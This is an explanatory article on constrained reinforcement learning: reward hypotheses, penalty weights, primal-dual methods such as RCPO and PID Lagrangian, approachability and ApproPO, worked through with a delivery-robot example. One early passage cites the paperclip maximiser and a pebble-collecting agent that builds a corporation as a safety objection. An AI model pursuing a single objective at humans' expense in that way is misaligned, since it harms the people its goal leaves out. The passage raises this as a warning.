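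In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Sutton and colleagues (2021) defend a different hypothesis, that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff to protect them from thieves. Researchers on the board game Go once treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. The program AlphaZero learned all of them, and how to balance them, from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. On this view, many apparent objectives are means to one end, and an agent that pursues that end will work out the trade-offs better than a designer could.

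The argument is persuasive when there is a single goal that the designer can state. It is less persuasive for the delivery robot, because avoiding pedestrians does not help it deliver parcels, so the robot will avoid them only as far as its reward makes it.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that no linear weighting selects some solutions, and that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors are more general. Their most serious objection concerns safety. Silver and colleagues had suggested that an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might learn to persuade people, invent technology and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. An agent with a single reward has no reason to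 spare anything that the reward leaves out. Adding rewards reduces this danger only for the harms that the designer thought of, and the agent still needs a rule for combining the rewards. Vamplew and colleagues accept that several objectives would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

Critics of the reward hypothesis also point out that animals balance hunger, thirst and pain, and value food more when they are hungry. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) finds that this alone does not refute the hypothesis. A fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and the value of food can depend on hunger if the state includes the level of hunger. The difficulty is the form that drives take. The paper describes an organism's instrumental goals as minimal criteria, and a safety limit is the same kind of requirement.

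In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a task as a ranking of all policies and ask when a scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action produces the same ranking. They prove that, for a task that balances several rewards, such a scalar reward exists only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting of those rewards. The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into a group's. A constraint ranks the policies that meet the cost limit first, from highest reward to lowest, followed by those that exceed it, from lowest cost to highest. No scalar reward produces this ranking unless every policy meets the limit, none does, or maximising reward and minimising cost rank all policies identically.

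For the robot with its original two routes and a limit of 1, policies improve as the share p of fast trips rises to 1/4, and get worse beyond that. But the expected value of any scalar reward, including the penalised reward, changes at a constant rate as p grows, so it cannot peak at 1/4.

These limits depend largely on treating a task as a ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if the task is to follow one deterministic policy that needs no memory, some reward always makes that policy optimal. Even the middle route becomes optimal if it alone earns a reward. Silver and colleagues also observe that a reward can be chosen to encode any behaviour. However, the designer must already know the desired behaviour to write such a reward. Skalse and Abate prefer rankings because learning in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare the imperfect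 ones correctly. Even if a reward only has to make the right policy optimal, it cannot fully capture the robot's constrained problem, because the randomised solution can at best tie with other policies.

Defenders of scalar rewards can question whether a limit on an average is a coherent goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a scalar reward can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a consistent treatment of delay. The other four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and constraints can violate two of them.

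The first of these is independence. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Let A and C both be "always slow" and let B be a half-and-half mix of the fast and slow routes. Under a cost limit of 1, A is better than B, because B has a cost of 2. But the coin toss between A and C gives a reward of 6, while the coin toss between B and C gives a reward of 7 at a cost of exactly 1, which is within the limit. The second coin toss is therefore better, which violates independence.

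The second is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In the robot example, A is the optimum, B is "always slow" and C is "always fast". A alone ranks above B, but mixing in any amount of C exceeds the limit and ranks below B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

Someone who accepts the axioms can therefore regard the constraint as a poor statement of what the designer wants. On this view, if close passes are bad, each should count equally, however many other deliveries were safe. But some limits are meant to apply to a total. Under a cap on a factory's yearly emissions, whether another tonne is acceptable depends on how much the factory has already emitted, so the goal itself violates independence.

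In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) keep independence and give up continuity. They assume that one outcome is infinitely bad, so any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. No scalar reward can represent these preferences, so the agent needs a reward with two parts. It compares policies on safety first and uses the second part only to break ties. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, optimal policies then keep many convenient properties of the ordinary problem that constrained problems lack. However, the agent will give up any amount of reward for the slightest gain in safety, and because estimates of risk are rarely equal, the second part may hardly ever affect its choice. In any one finite environment, a scalar reward with a large enough penalty would select the same policies, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

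What a scalar reward can express also depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose the limit is one close pass on each delivery, not one on average. If the state includes a count of passes so far, an ordinary reward can penalise the second pass but not the first. Bowling and colleagues similarly enlarge the state to handle an aversion to variable returns, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) cites recent work of this kind on keeping a total within a chosen range. These constructions are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which requires the scalar problem to have the same states as the original.

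*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints, but recommends working on simpler problems first. Many constrained methods repeatedly solve problems with a weighted reward, so better algorithms for a single reward also improve these methods.

### What weights are good for

Weights set an exchange rate between rewards. If the company knows what a kilowatt-hour and a late parcel each cost, the weighted sum is its total cost, and no limit is needed. A safety limit comes with no such rate, and Paternain and colleagues note that stating the limit is often considerably simpler than choosing weights.

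Weights are also useful when nobody knows in advance what limit is reasonable. The designer can train policies under many weights and show the outcomes to the people who must decide. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to trade travel time and energy use against expected harm. Its engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for accidents, so the people who are responsible should see the options. Vamplew and colleagues propose learning a set of policies, choosing one, and reviewing the choice after deployment. If priorities change, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining. If something goes wrong, the record shows which trade-off the system was making.

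Trying only the extreme weights can miss the optimal policy, because randomising among the policies they produce cannot always reconstruct it, contrary to what *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests. If the middle route earned 9 instead of 7, it would be the best choice for every λ between 0.5 and 1.5. A designer who tried only λ = 0 and λ = 2 would find only the fast and slow routes, and a mixture of these earns only 8 at a cost of 2. If the company rules out randomised policies, even a search over all weights can miss a good route that lies in a dent, as the original middle route did.

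The separate rewards may be unknown. *LEMUR* (2026) learns one reward model from each stream of human feedback, then trains a set of policies on the resulting vector of rewards in continuous-control tasks. The usual way of learning from human comparisons, also common for language models, fits a single reward, which can blur distinct criteria. Keeping the criteria separate lets people see which trade-offs are possible before they choose one.

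## How can training find the right penalty weight by itself?

A designer who knows the cost limit but not the right penalty weight can let training find the weight. Primal-dual methods do this by alternating between improving the policy for the current weight and adjusting the weight based on how the measured cost compares with the limit.

### From a limit to a moving weight

With one limit, the problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. Its Lagrangian puts the reward and the limit into a single expression:

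L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

When λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so the best policy is the same as under the penalised reward r − λc.

The constant matters once λ can change. Suppose one player chooses the policy to maximise L, and an opponent then chooses λ to minimise it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_R. The first player therefore does best with the policy that solves the constrained problem.

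Training lets the two players move in turn. L changes with λ at the rate −(J_C − d), so the opponent lowers L with the step

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how much each measurement changes the weight. The maximum keeps the weight from becoming negative, since a negative weight would reward the agent for causing harm.

### Can the best weight reach the best reward?

Now suppose the opponent moves first and the policy responds. The dual function, D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ), is the highest value any policy can reach against a given weight λ. It is never lower than the reward of the best feasible policy, because the term −λ(J_C − d) is never negative for a policy within the limit. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the reward achievable within the limit, and the smallest value of D is the tightest of these bounds. If this bound is still above the true optimum, the difference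 is called a duality gap, and even the best weight does not solve the designer's problem.

The gap is normally zero for convex problems, but the expected return is not a concave function of the policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The theorem also allows the policy to use any probability distribution over actions. The proof treats the best achievable reward as a function of the limit. This function is concave because policies can be mixed, and a classical theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

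For the delivery robot, L = 6 + 4p − λ(4p − 1), where p is the share of trips by the fast route. When λ is below 1, L is largest at p = 1, so D(λ) = 10 − 3λ. When λ is above 1, L is largest at p = 0, so D(λ) = 6 + λ. D is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 7, the reward of the best feasible policy. If the company insisted on a single route for all deliveries, D would stay the same but the best feasible reward would drop to 6, leaving a gap of 1 between that reward and the minimum of D.

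Slater's condition also limits how large the weight has to be. Let the Slater constant ζ be the limit minus the cost of the safest policy. At the best weight λ*, the safest policy gives L a value of its own reward plus λ*ζ, which cannot exceed D(λ*), the optimal reward. So λ* is at most the difference between the optimal reward and the safest policy's reward, divided by ζ. For the robot, this bound is (7 − 6)/1 = 1, which happens to be the exact weight. The bound becomes very large when even the safest policy barely meets the limit.

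A neural network can represent only some policies, so a gap may reappear. Paternain and colleagues show that this gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error, with a factor that grows as γ approaches 1. They add that most policy networks cannot approximate every distribution, because they output only a mean and sometimes a variance. In their test, an agent on a grid had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap practically vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each weight, and shrank more slowly when they took only one policy learning step per weight update. It grew when they merged neighbouring states to make the policy coarser.

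### Why the weight keeps cycling

A zero gap guarantees the right value of D, but the designer needs a policy. At λ = 1 all the robot's policies tie, so the right weight does not identify p = 1/4. The update rule does not solve this problem. Suppose in each round the robot adopts the best route for the current weight, measures its average cost, and updates the weight with η = 0.4. A round on the fast route raises λ by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and a round on the slow route lowers it by 0.4.

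| Round | Penalty weight | Best route | Cost | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Slow | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | Slow | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Slow | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Fast | 4 | 2.0 |

The cycle then repeats forever. Over four rounds the cost averages exactly 1 and the reward exactly 7, so the robot solves the problem on average. But it never follows a policy that solves it. In three rounds the robot is too cautious, and in the other its cost is four times the limit. If training stops after round 4, the company gets a robot that always crosses the square.

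Changing the step size η doesn't help. A smaller η keeps the weight closer to 1, but the robot still switches between its two extreme policies, and it reacts later. With η = 0.01 and a starting weight of 0, it takes the fast route for the first 34 rounds. Averaging the weights doesn't help either, because their average over the cycle is 1.4, and at that weight the robot would always take the slow route.

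Averaging the policies does work, and the standard convergence proofs for primal-dual methods apply to this average. To use it, the company would have to store the policy from every round and draw one at random for each delivery. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of the stored networks does not average the policies, so it can't replace this procedure.

They also show that slow learning makes the swings worse. In their monitoring problem, one weight passed the point where the agent should change its behaviour after about 382,000 short runs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. The weight kept growing in the meantime, so the agent broke its requirements by more before its behaviour changed.

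### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) combined the moving weight with actor-critic learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the return that will follow. In RCPO, the critic estimates the future penalised reward r − λc, and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. The critic updates fastest, the actor more slowly, and the weight λ slowest. The critic and the actor therefore each learn while the slower parts hardly change.

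The critic learns from the fact that the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This holds for discounted sums, but a designer may want to limit something else, such as a motor's average torque or the probability of a crash. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the actor and critic with the discounted cost as a guide, and update λ using the designer's actual constraint, measured over whole episodes.

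Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a feasible policy, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original limit. A local minimum is a setting of the network's parameters from which no small change lowers the cost, so the assumption means that training can't get stuck at one where the agent is still unsafe. They give the example of a robot that can always learn to apply no torque. The assumption is a strong one for a neural network, and hard to check. The theorem also guarantees only that the policy is feasible, so a delivery robot that always took the slow route would satisfy it.

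The theorem also does not rule out cycling. Its proof assumes that the policy converges to a definite limit for each weight, and the standard argument behind the proof requires that limit to vary continuously with the weight. The delivery robot fails this requirement because its best policy jumps from always fast to always slow at λ = 1.

Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a small grid where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. With limits of 1 and 50 per cent on the probability of failure, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a primal-dual method without the discounted guide. They then trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average torque below 25 per cent, and compared RCPO with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows RCPO's final results beside those of the fixed penalty that earned the most reward within the limit.

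| Robot | RCPO: torque | RCPO: reward | Best fixed penalty within the limit | Its torque | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1,138.5 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | None | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |

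The results mostly support adjusting the weight during training. A fixed penalty of 0.1 worked well on Ant, stopped HalfCheetah from earning any reward, and was too weak for Swimmer and Humanoid, so no single value suited all six robots. RCPO ended near or below the limit on every robot, though Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah finished slightly over it and Ant stayed well below it.

On Walker2d, RCPO did clearly worse than a fixed penalty. The robot trained with a fixed weight of 0.1 earned a reward of 823.5 with a torque of only 13.6 per cent, and the robot trained without any penalty also met the limit and earned far more. RCPO may have done worse because its robot's torque was too high early in training, which raised the weight while the robot was still learning to walk.

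*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar advantage outside robotics. An agent with a learned weight had to follow power demand while keeping temperatures within limits. It broke the limits less often, and by smaller amounts, than agents with fixed weights, although early in training it followed demand and ignored the limits.

### PPO-Lagrangian and control theory

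Tessler and colleagues trained their robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large policy changes in any one update. PPO with a moving weight is usually called PPO-Lagrangian. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes a version with two refinements.

It has separate critics for reward and cost. A single critic for r − λc is out of date as soon as λ moves, whereas separate estimates can be recombined at once with the new weight. It also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that the policy maximises

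(J_R − λJ_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing the penalised objective by 1 + λ doesn't change the best policy for a given λ, but it prevents a large λ from causing an excessively large update. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost has a weight of 0.9.

These refinements do not stop the cycling. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost overshoot or oscillate in most of the Safety Gym tasks, which they explain with control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and cruise control. Apart from its floor at zero, λ is η times the sum of all past excesses over the limit. A controller that reacts to such a running total, called an integral controller, responds with a delay. The weight keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high weight then drives the cost far below the limit, and the swing begins again in the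 other direction.

The remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

I is the running total, also kept at or above zero. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even while the cost is within the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the classic update.

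The effect appears in the delivery robot example if the robot changes its policy gradually, as a neural network does. Suppose the robot changes its share of fast trips by 0.1(1 − λ) each round. The share starts at 0.45, and the integral part of λ starts at 1. The table compares the robot's cost under integral control alone (K_I = 0.4) and with an added proportional term (K_P = 1).

| Round | Cost, integral only | Cost, with proportional term |
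|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.76 | 1.02 |

With integral control alone, the cost keeps swinging between about 0.2 and 1.8. With the proportional term added, it settles at the limit, and the robot ends up with the randomised policy that solves its problem. This works only if the robot learns gradually. If it jumped to the best route for each new weight, it would still always be at one of the two extremes.

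Stooke and colleagues found the same damping in Safety Gym, for instance when a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons. Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillations, but it made the weight jump between extremes and lowered the reward. Adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training in all four tasks they examined, for every K_I below 0.1. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

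If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right penalty weight also becomes ten times larger, and a controller that was well tuned for the original rewards takes much longer to reach it. They addressed this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Learning was then almost identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

PID control is easy to adopt, and the software library OmniSafe offers it as a module for any policy-gradient algorithm. But it does not outperform the classic update in every test. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the classic update applied to TRPO, PPO's predecessor, even after considerable tuning. On one navigation task, PID control had a lower average cost than the classic update (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst one per cent of its episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for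 the classic update.

The running total can also become a problem when the limit is tight and the first policies are very unsafe, because it grows quickly and takes a long time to shrink. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average in which older excesses gradually count for less. Training can then settle only at a policy that still exceeds the limit slightly, because if the excess stayed at zero, the average would shrink and the penalty weight would fall with it.

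### Making the final policy the right one

Damping works by changing how the weight moves. A different approach changes the problem so that each weight has only one best policy. The usual tool is entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. The agent receives a bonus of τ times its entropy, which makes it prefer a mixture when two actions are nearly equally good. The delivery robot's best share of fast trips then becomes

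p = 1 / (1 + exp(4(λ − 1)/τ))

As λ passes 1, this share now falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 instead of jumping. With τ = 0.4, a weight of about 1.11 makes p = 1/4 the single best choice. The update can now converge even if the robot adopts the best policy for every new weight. With η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the share of fast trips over the first seven rounds is 1.00, 1.00, 0.98, 0.75, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.25. With η = 0.4, the steps are too large and the robot still oscillates. If the designer adds less entropy, the steps must be smaller for the update to converge.

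In problems with many states, the bonus also costs some reward, because it favours randomness where none is needed. Many methods add a second regulariser, which shrinks the weight slightly in each round:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_C − d))

This gradually reduces the influence of past errors, which helps the proofs, but it brings back the small permanent violation. The weight stops changing only when J_C − d = μλ. With μ = 0.1, the robot's cost settles at about 1.11. A designer can compensate by setting the limit slightly lower than necessary.

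In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) use both regularisers and prove that the last iterate, the policy at the end of training, comes within any chosen error ε of the optimum and of meeting every limit. Earlier proofs for comparable methods covered only one constraint. Müller and colleagues also tested the method on a random problem with five states and five actions, where the agent had to learn the transition probabilities. The method without regularisers kept breaking its constraint throughout the run, while the regularised one settled. A larger step size only made the unregularised method oscillate faster. Stooke and colleagues saw a different result, perhaps because they sped up only the weight's updates, whereas here the policy and the weight share one step size.

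The proof guarantees only slow convergence. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improves on this considerably. It starts from dual descent, which uses an inner loop to solve the entropy-regularised problem almost completely before each change of the weight. Halving the error then takes about four times as many policy updates, but the inner loop is cumbersome.

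Their main result is that a single policy update per round is enough. The weight changes only slightly each round, so the best policy does too, and a policy that starts near it can stay near it. If training begins with a policy nearly optimal for the first weight, halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. After the last round, the method trains one final policy with the weight fixed, which the designer can deploy. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs does not require that episodes can start in every state. In a small test problem, the method approached the constrained optimum faster than five earlier methods and without oscillating.

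Optimistic updates leave the agent's objective alone and correct the weight using the latest change in the violation. If gₜ is the excess J_C − d in round t, the update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + ηgₜ + ω(gₜ − gₜ₋₁))

This is the proportional term in another form, because a weight that contains K_P · gₜ changes by K_P(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) from one round to the next. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that when the learner takes one gradient step per round, the optimistic update is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, a classical technique that subtracts a squared penalty from the Lagrangian.

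In the robot example, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is 7 for every p. Subtracting the squared penalty (k/2)(4p − 1)² lowers it everywhere except at p = 1/4, which becomes the only best choice. Unlike using the squared penalty alone, this does not push the cost above the limit, because λ already balances reward against cost at p = 1/4. The practical advantage of the optimistic form is that the agent still trains on an ordinary penalised reward.

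Several papers extend these ideas. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID control with a controller that estimates the combined disturbance to the cost and compensates for it. It shows that the PID and classic updates are special cases of this method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to learn a separate penalty weight for each state, and an augmented Lagrangian to keep the learning stable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimistic updates to language models.

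The proofs are still ahead of the experiments. Lu and colleagues tested their method only on problems with few states and leave large control tasks to future work. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends regularised updates to unknown environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but its experiment is also small and synthetic. The paper plots single training runs because when several runs oscillate out of step, their average can look smooth even though each run keeps breaking the limit.

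## Can switching among policies meet limits that no single reward can?

The penalty weight in the robot example kept cycling. No single policy in the cycle solved the robot's problem, but the averages over a full cycle were exactly right. Some methods use this by letting the agent switch among several policies and requiring only that the averages meet the limits.

### Steering an average into a target set

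The theory began with David Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Two players repeat a game many times, and the payoff of each round is a vector, or list of numbers. The first player wants the payoff to lie in a target set. When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem gives the lowest payoff the player can force in one round. With two or more numbers, simple counterexamples rule out such a guarantee, as *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains. The player therefore tries to control the average payoff over all rounds. A target set is approachable if some strategy brings this average ever closer to the set, whatever the opponent does.

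For the delivery robot, the vector is (reward, cost), and the target set contains every pair with a reward of at least 7 and a cost of at most 1. Assume that every fast trip has exactly 4 close passes. The fast route then gives (10, 4) and the slow route gives (6, 0), so neither pair is in the set.

Blackwell's strategy finds the point of the set nearest to the average so far, and picks the action that moves the average furthest in the direction of that point. After one fast trip the average is (10, 4) and the nearest point is (10, 1). Only the cost has to fall, so the robot takes the slow route. After three slow trips the average is (7, 1), which is in the set, and the robot may take any action. If it takes the fast route again, three more slow trips follow.

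The strategy works for a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, if for every direction the player has an action that scores at least as high as the set's lowest-scoring point. In the direction that adds reward and subtracts cost with equal weight, the lowest-scoring point of the robot's target set scores 7 − 1 = 6, and both routes also score 6. If the target required a reward of 7.5, the lowest score would be 6.5. Neither route could reach that score, so the set would not be approachable.

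The condition also determines the speed. Let dₙ be the distance from the average to the set after n rounds, and let M be the largest distance between any one payoff and the point the player aims at. On average, the next payoff lies level with that point or beyond it, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

(n + 1)² dₙ₊₁² ≤ n² dₙ² + M²

The quantity n²dₙ² therefore grows by at most M² per round, so after T rounds the distance is at most M/√T. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) describes this rate as optimal.

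### Weights that follow the direction to the target

In *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, Mannor and Shimkin (2004) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state. Their agent computes the direction u from its average reward vector so far to the nearest point of the target set. It then learns from the scalar reward u · m, where m is the reward vector at each step. This scalar is a weighted sum whose weights change with the average. When the robot is over its cost limit and has enough reward, all the weight is on cost.

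Learning a policy takes time, and the direction keeps changing. One of the two algorithms keeps a fixed set of directions, with a separate learner for each. Whenever the agent returns to a reference state, it checks its average and switches to the learner whose direction fits best. The other algorithm holds the current direction fixed long enough to learn a good policy for it, then computes a new direction and repeats the process.

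The number of directions can grow exponentially with the number of rewards, but nine were enough in a simulated greenhouse where the acceptable humidity depended on the temperature and an adversary controlled the weather. The switching agent reached the target, which no fixed policy could guarantee.

A designer may know the cost limit but not how much reward to require. Mannor and Shimkin let the agent estimate the most reward it can earn within the limit. Each direction that gives reward some weight yields an upper bound on that reward, just as each penalty weight does through the dual function. The agent aims for the smallest of these bounds.

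One experiment used a queue with room for nine messages, where the agent had to keep its average service rate below a limit. As the limit fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and then 0.55, the estimated best reward fell from 4.02 to 3.92 and then 3.45. The averages typically settled at the corner of the target set, apart from fluctuations due to exploration.

Mannor and Shimkin acknowledge that, without an adversary, one randomised policy can reach any approachable set. A policy with p = 1/4 could therefore give the robot the same average as switching. The advantage of switching is that the robot only has to solve ordinary single-reward tasks.

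### ApproPO

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) introduces ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimisation), an algorithm that applies approachability during training and returns a mixture of policies. The designer chooses a vector of measurements, such as distance travelled and collisions, and a convex set that must contain their expected totals.

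Separate limits on each cost form one such set, but there are many others. For example, the designer can require the agent to spread its visits almost evenly over an area. No fixed reward can express this in general, because the reward for visiting a place should shrink as the agent goes there more often. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* proves a similar general result for convex goals and turns the problem into a game between a policy and a changing reward.

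ApproPO repeats four steps:

1. An online learner, an algorithm that revises its choice after every round, picks a vector of weights λ.
2. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a policy for the scalar reward −λ · z, where z is the vector of measurements at each step.
3. The agent runs this policy several times and averages the measured totals.
4. The online learner shifts the weights towards the measurements that are furthest from their targets, and keeps the weight vector's length at or below 1.

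After T rounds, the output is a mixture of all T policies. The agent draws one of them at random before each episode and follows it to the end.

For the robot, let the two measurements be the shortfall in reward, 7 − r, and the excess cost, c − 1, both of which must average at most zero. The fast route gives (−3, 3) and the slow route gives (1, −1), so the fast route is better exactly when the weight on reward is larger than the weight on cost. With a step size of 0.1, the weights could change as follows.

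| Round | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Always fast |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Always slow |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Always slow |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Always slow |

The weights then return to their round 1 values. The mixture contains one fast policy for every three slow ones, so its average reward is 7 and its average cost is 1.

The proof treats the distance from the mixture to the target set as the highest average score that any fixed choice of allowed weights could get against the mixture. A good online learner scores almost as much on average as the best fixed choice. If the target is reachable, the learner cannot score above zero in any round, because each policy is the best reply to the current weights. The distance must therefore be small.

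Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the mixture's distance from the set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

Here B bounds the length of the measurement vector at each step, ε₀ is how far each policy may fall short of the best one, and ε₁ is the error in the measured totals. More rounds shrink only the first term, so if the learning algorithm keeps returning poor policies, longer training won't remove the error ε₀.

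The bound is also loose. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, totals can reach 100, and reducing the first term to 0.1 takes a million rounds, each with its own reinforcement-learning problem. In practice, ApproPO saves time by storing earlier policies. It reuses one that is good enough for the new weights, or starts learning from the best one if none is. When the designer only needs a policy mixture inside the set, learning can also stop before it finds the best policy for the current weights. To maximise a reward, the designer can run a binary search over the required reward.

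Step 2 can use any algorithm that learns from a reward, including the value-based algorithms that other constrained methods exclude. Each policy may be deterministic, because the mixture supplies the randomness. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) describes a related method that also returns a mixture. It stops when an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game are close enough to each other.

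### The comparison with RCPO

Miryoosefi and colleagues compared ApproPO with RCPO, the primal-dual method of Tessler and colleagues, on a small version of the grid where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. A random action replaced the agent's choice in 5 per cent of steps. Both methods had to keep the discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. RCPO maximised reward within this limit, whereas ApproPO only had to reach a reward of at least −0.17.

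Over 25 runs, ApproPO and RCPO both needed about 8,000 environment steps to satisfy the safety limit with similar rewards. This shows that ApproPO can match RCPO on an ordinary safety limit, but the comparison slightly favours ApproPO. Its required reward was set just below RCPO's final reward, whereas RCPO had to discover what reward was achievable.

In a second version of the test, ApproPO also had a diversity constraint. The distance between its visit probabilities and an even spread over the upper-right half of the grid, excluding rocks, could be at most 0.12. RCPO cannot enforce such a constraint. With the constraint added, ApproPO visited the area more evenly and still met the safety limit at a similar reward. The test covers only one small grid, so it gives little evidence of how many policies a larger task would need.

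### Keeping the weight running after training

State augmentation, the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, replaces the collection of policies with a single network that takes the penalty weight as an extra input. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for each of many weights. The usual weight update starts only in deployment. After every T₀ steps, the agent compares its measured cost with the limit and adjusts the weight, which changes the agent's behaviour.

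Their theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, that no measurement differs from its limit by more than B at any step, and that the measurements in each round are correct on average. The agent's long-run averages then meet all the limits with probability one, and its expected long-run reward is at most ηB²/2 below that of the best feasible policy, where η is the step size used to update the weight. With several limits, the proof needs B to bound the length of the vector of differences, which can be larger than any single difference. A second theorem allows biased measurements if the rounds are long enough and the dual function satisfies a further assumption.

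The weight enforces the limit because it keeps a running total of past violations. If it starts at zero, the total excess so far is at most λ/η. The proof shows that the weight is unlikely to grow without bound, so the average excess shrinks towards zero.

A smaller step size η gives a tighter guarantee on reward but lets the robot exceed the limit by more. With B = 3 for the robot and η = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a long-run reward within 0.045 of the optimum, but the robot's 34 fast trips at the start cause about 100 more close passes than the limit allows. With η = 0.4, the excess never goes above 5, but the theorem only guarantees a reward within 1.8 of the optimum. The actual long-run loss in this example is zero.

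In the monitoring problem, where no weights identify the right policy, each weight measures how far the agent has fallen behind its requirement for one place. When the weight for R₁ is above 1 and larger than the weight for R₂, the agent stays in R₁. The weight for R₁ then falls and the weight for R₂ rises until the agent changes its behaviour. In the simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the policy at R₁ switched between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy solves the problem on its own, but the agent spent an average of exactly a third of its time in R₁. An ordinary primal-dual learner would have had to relearn its behaviour after each switch.

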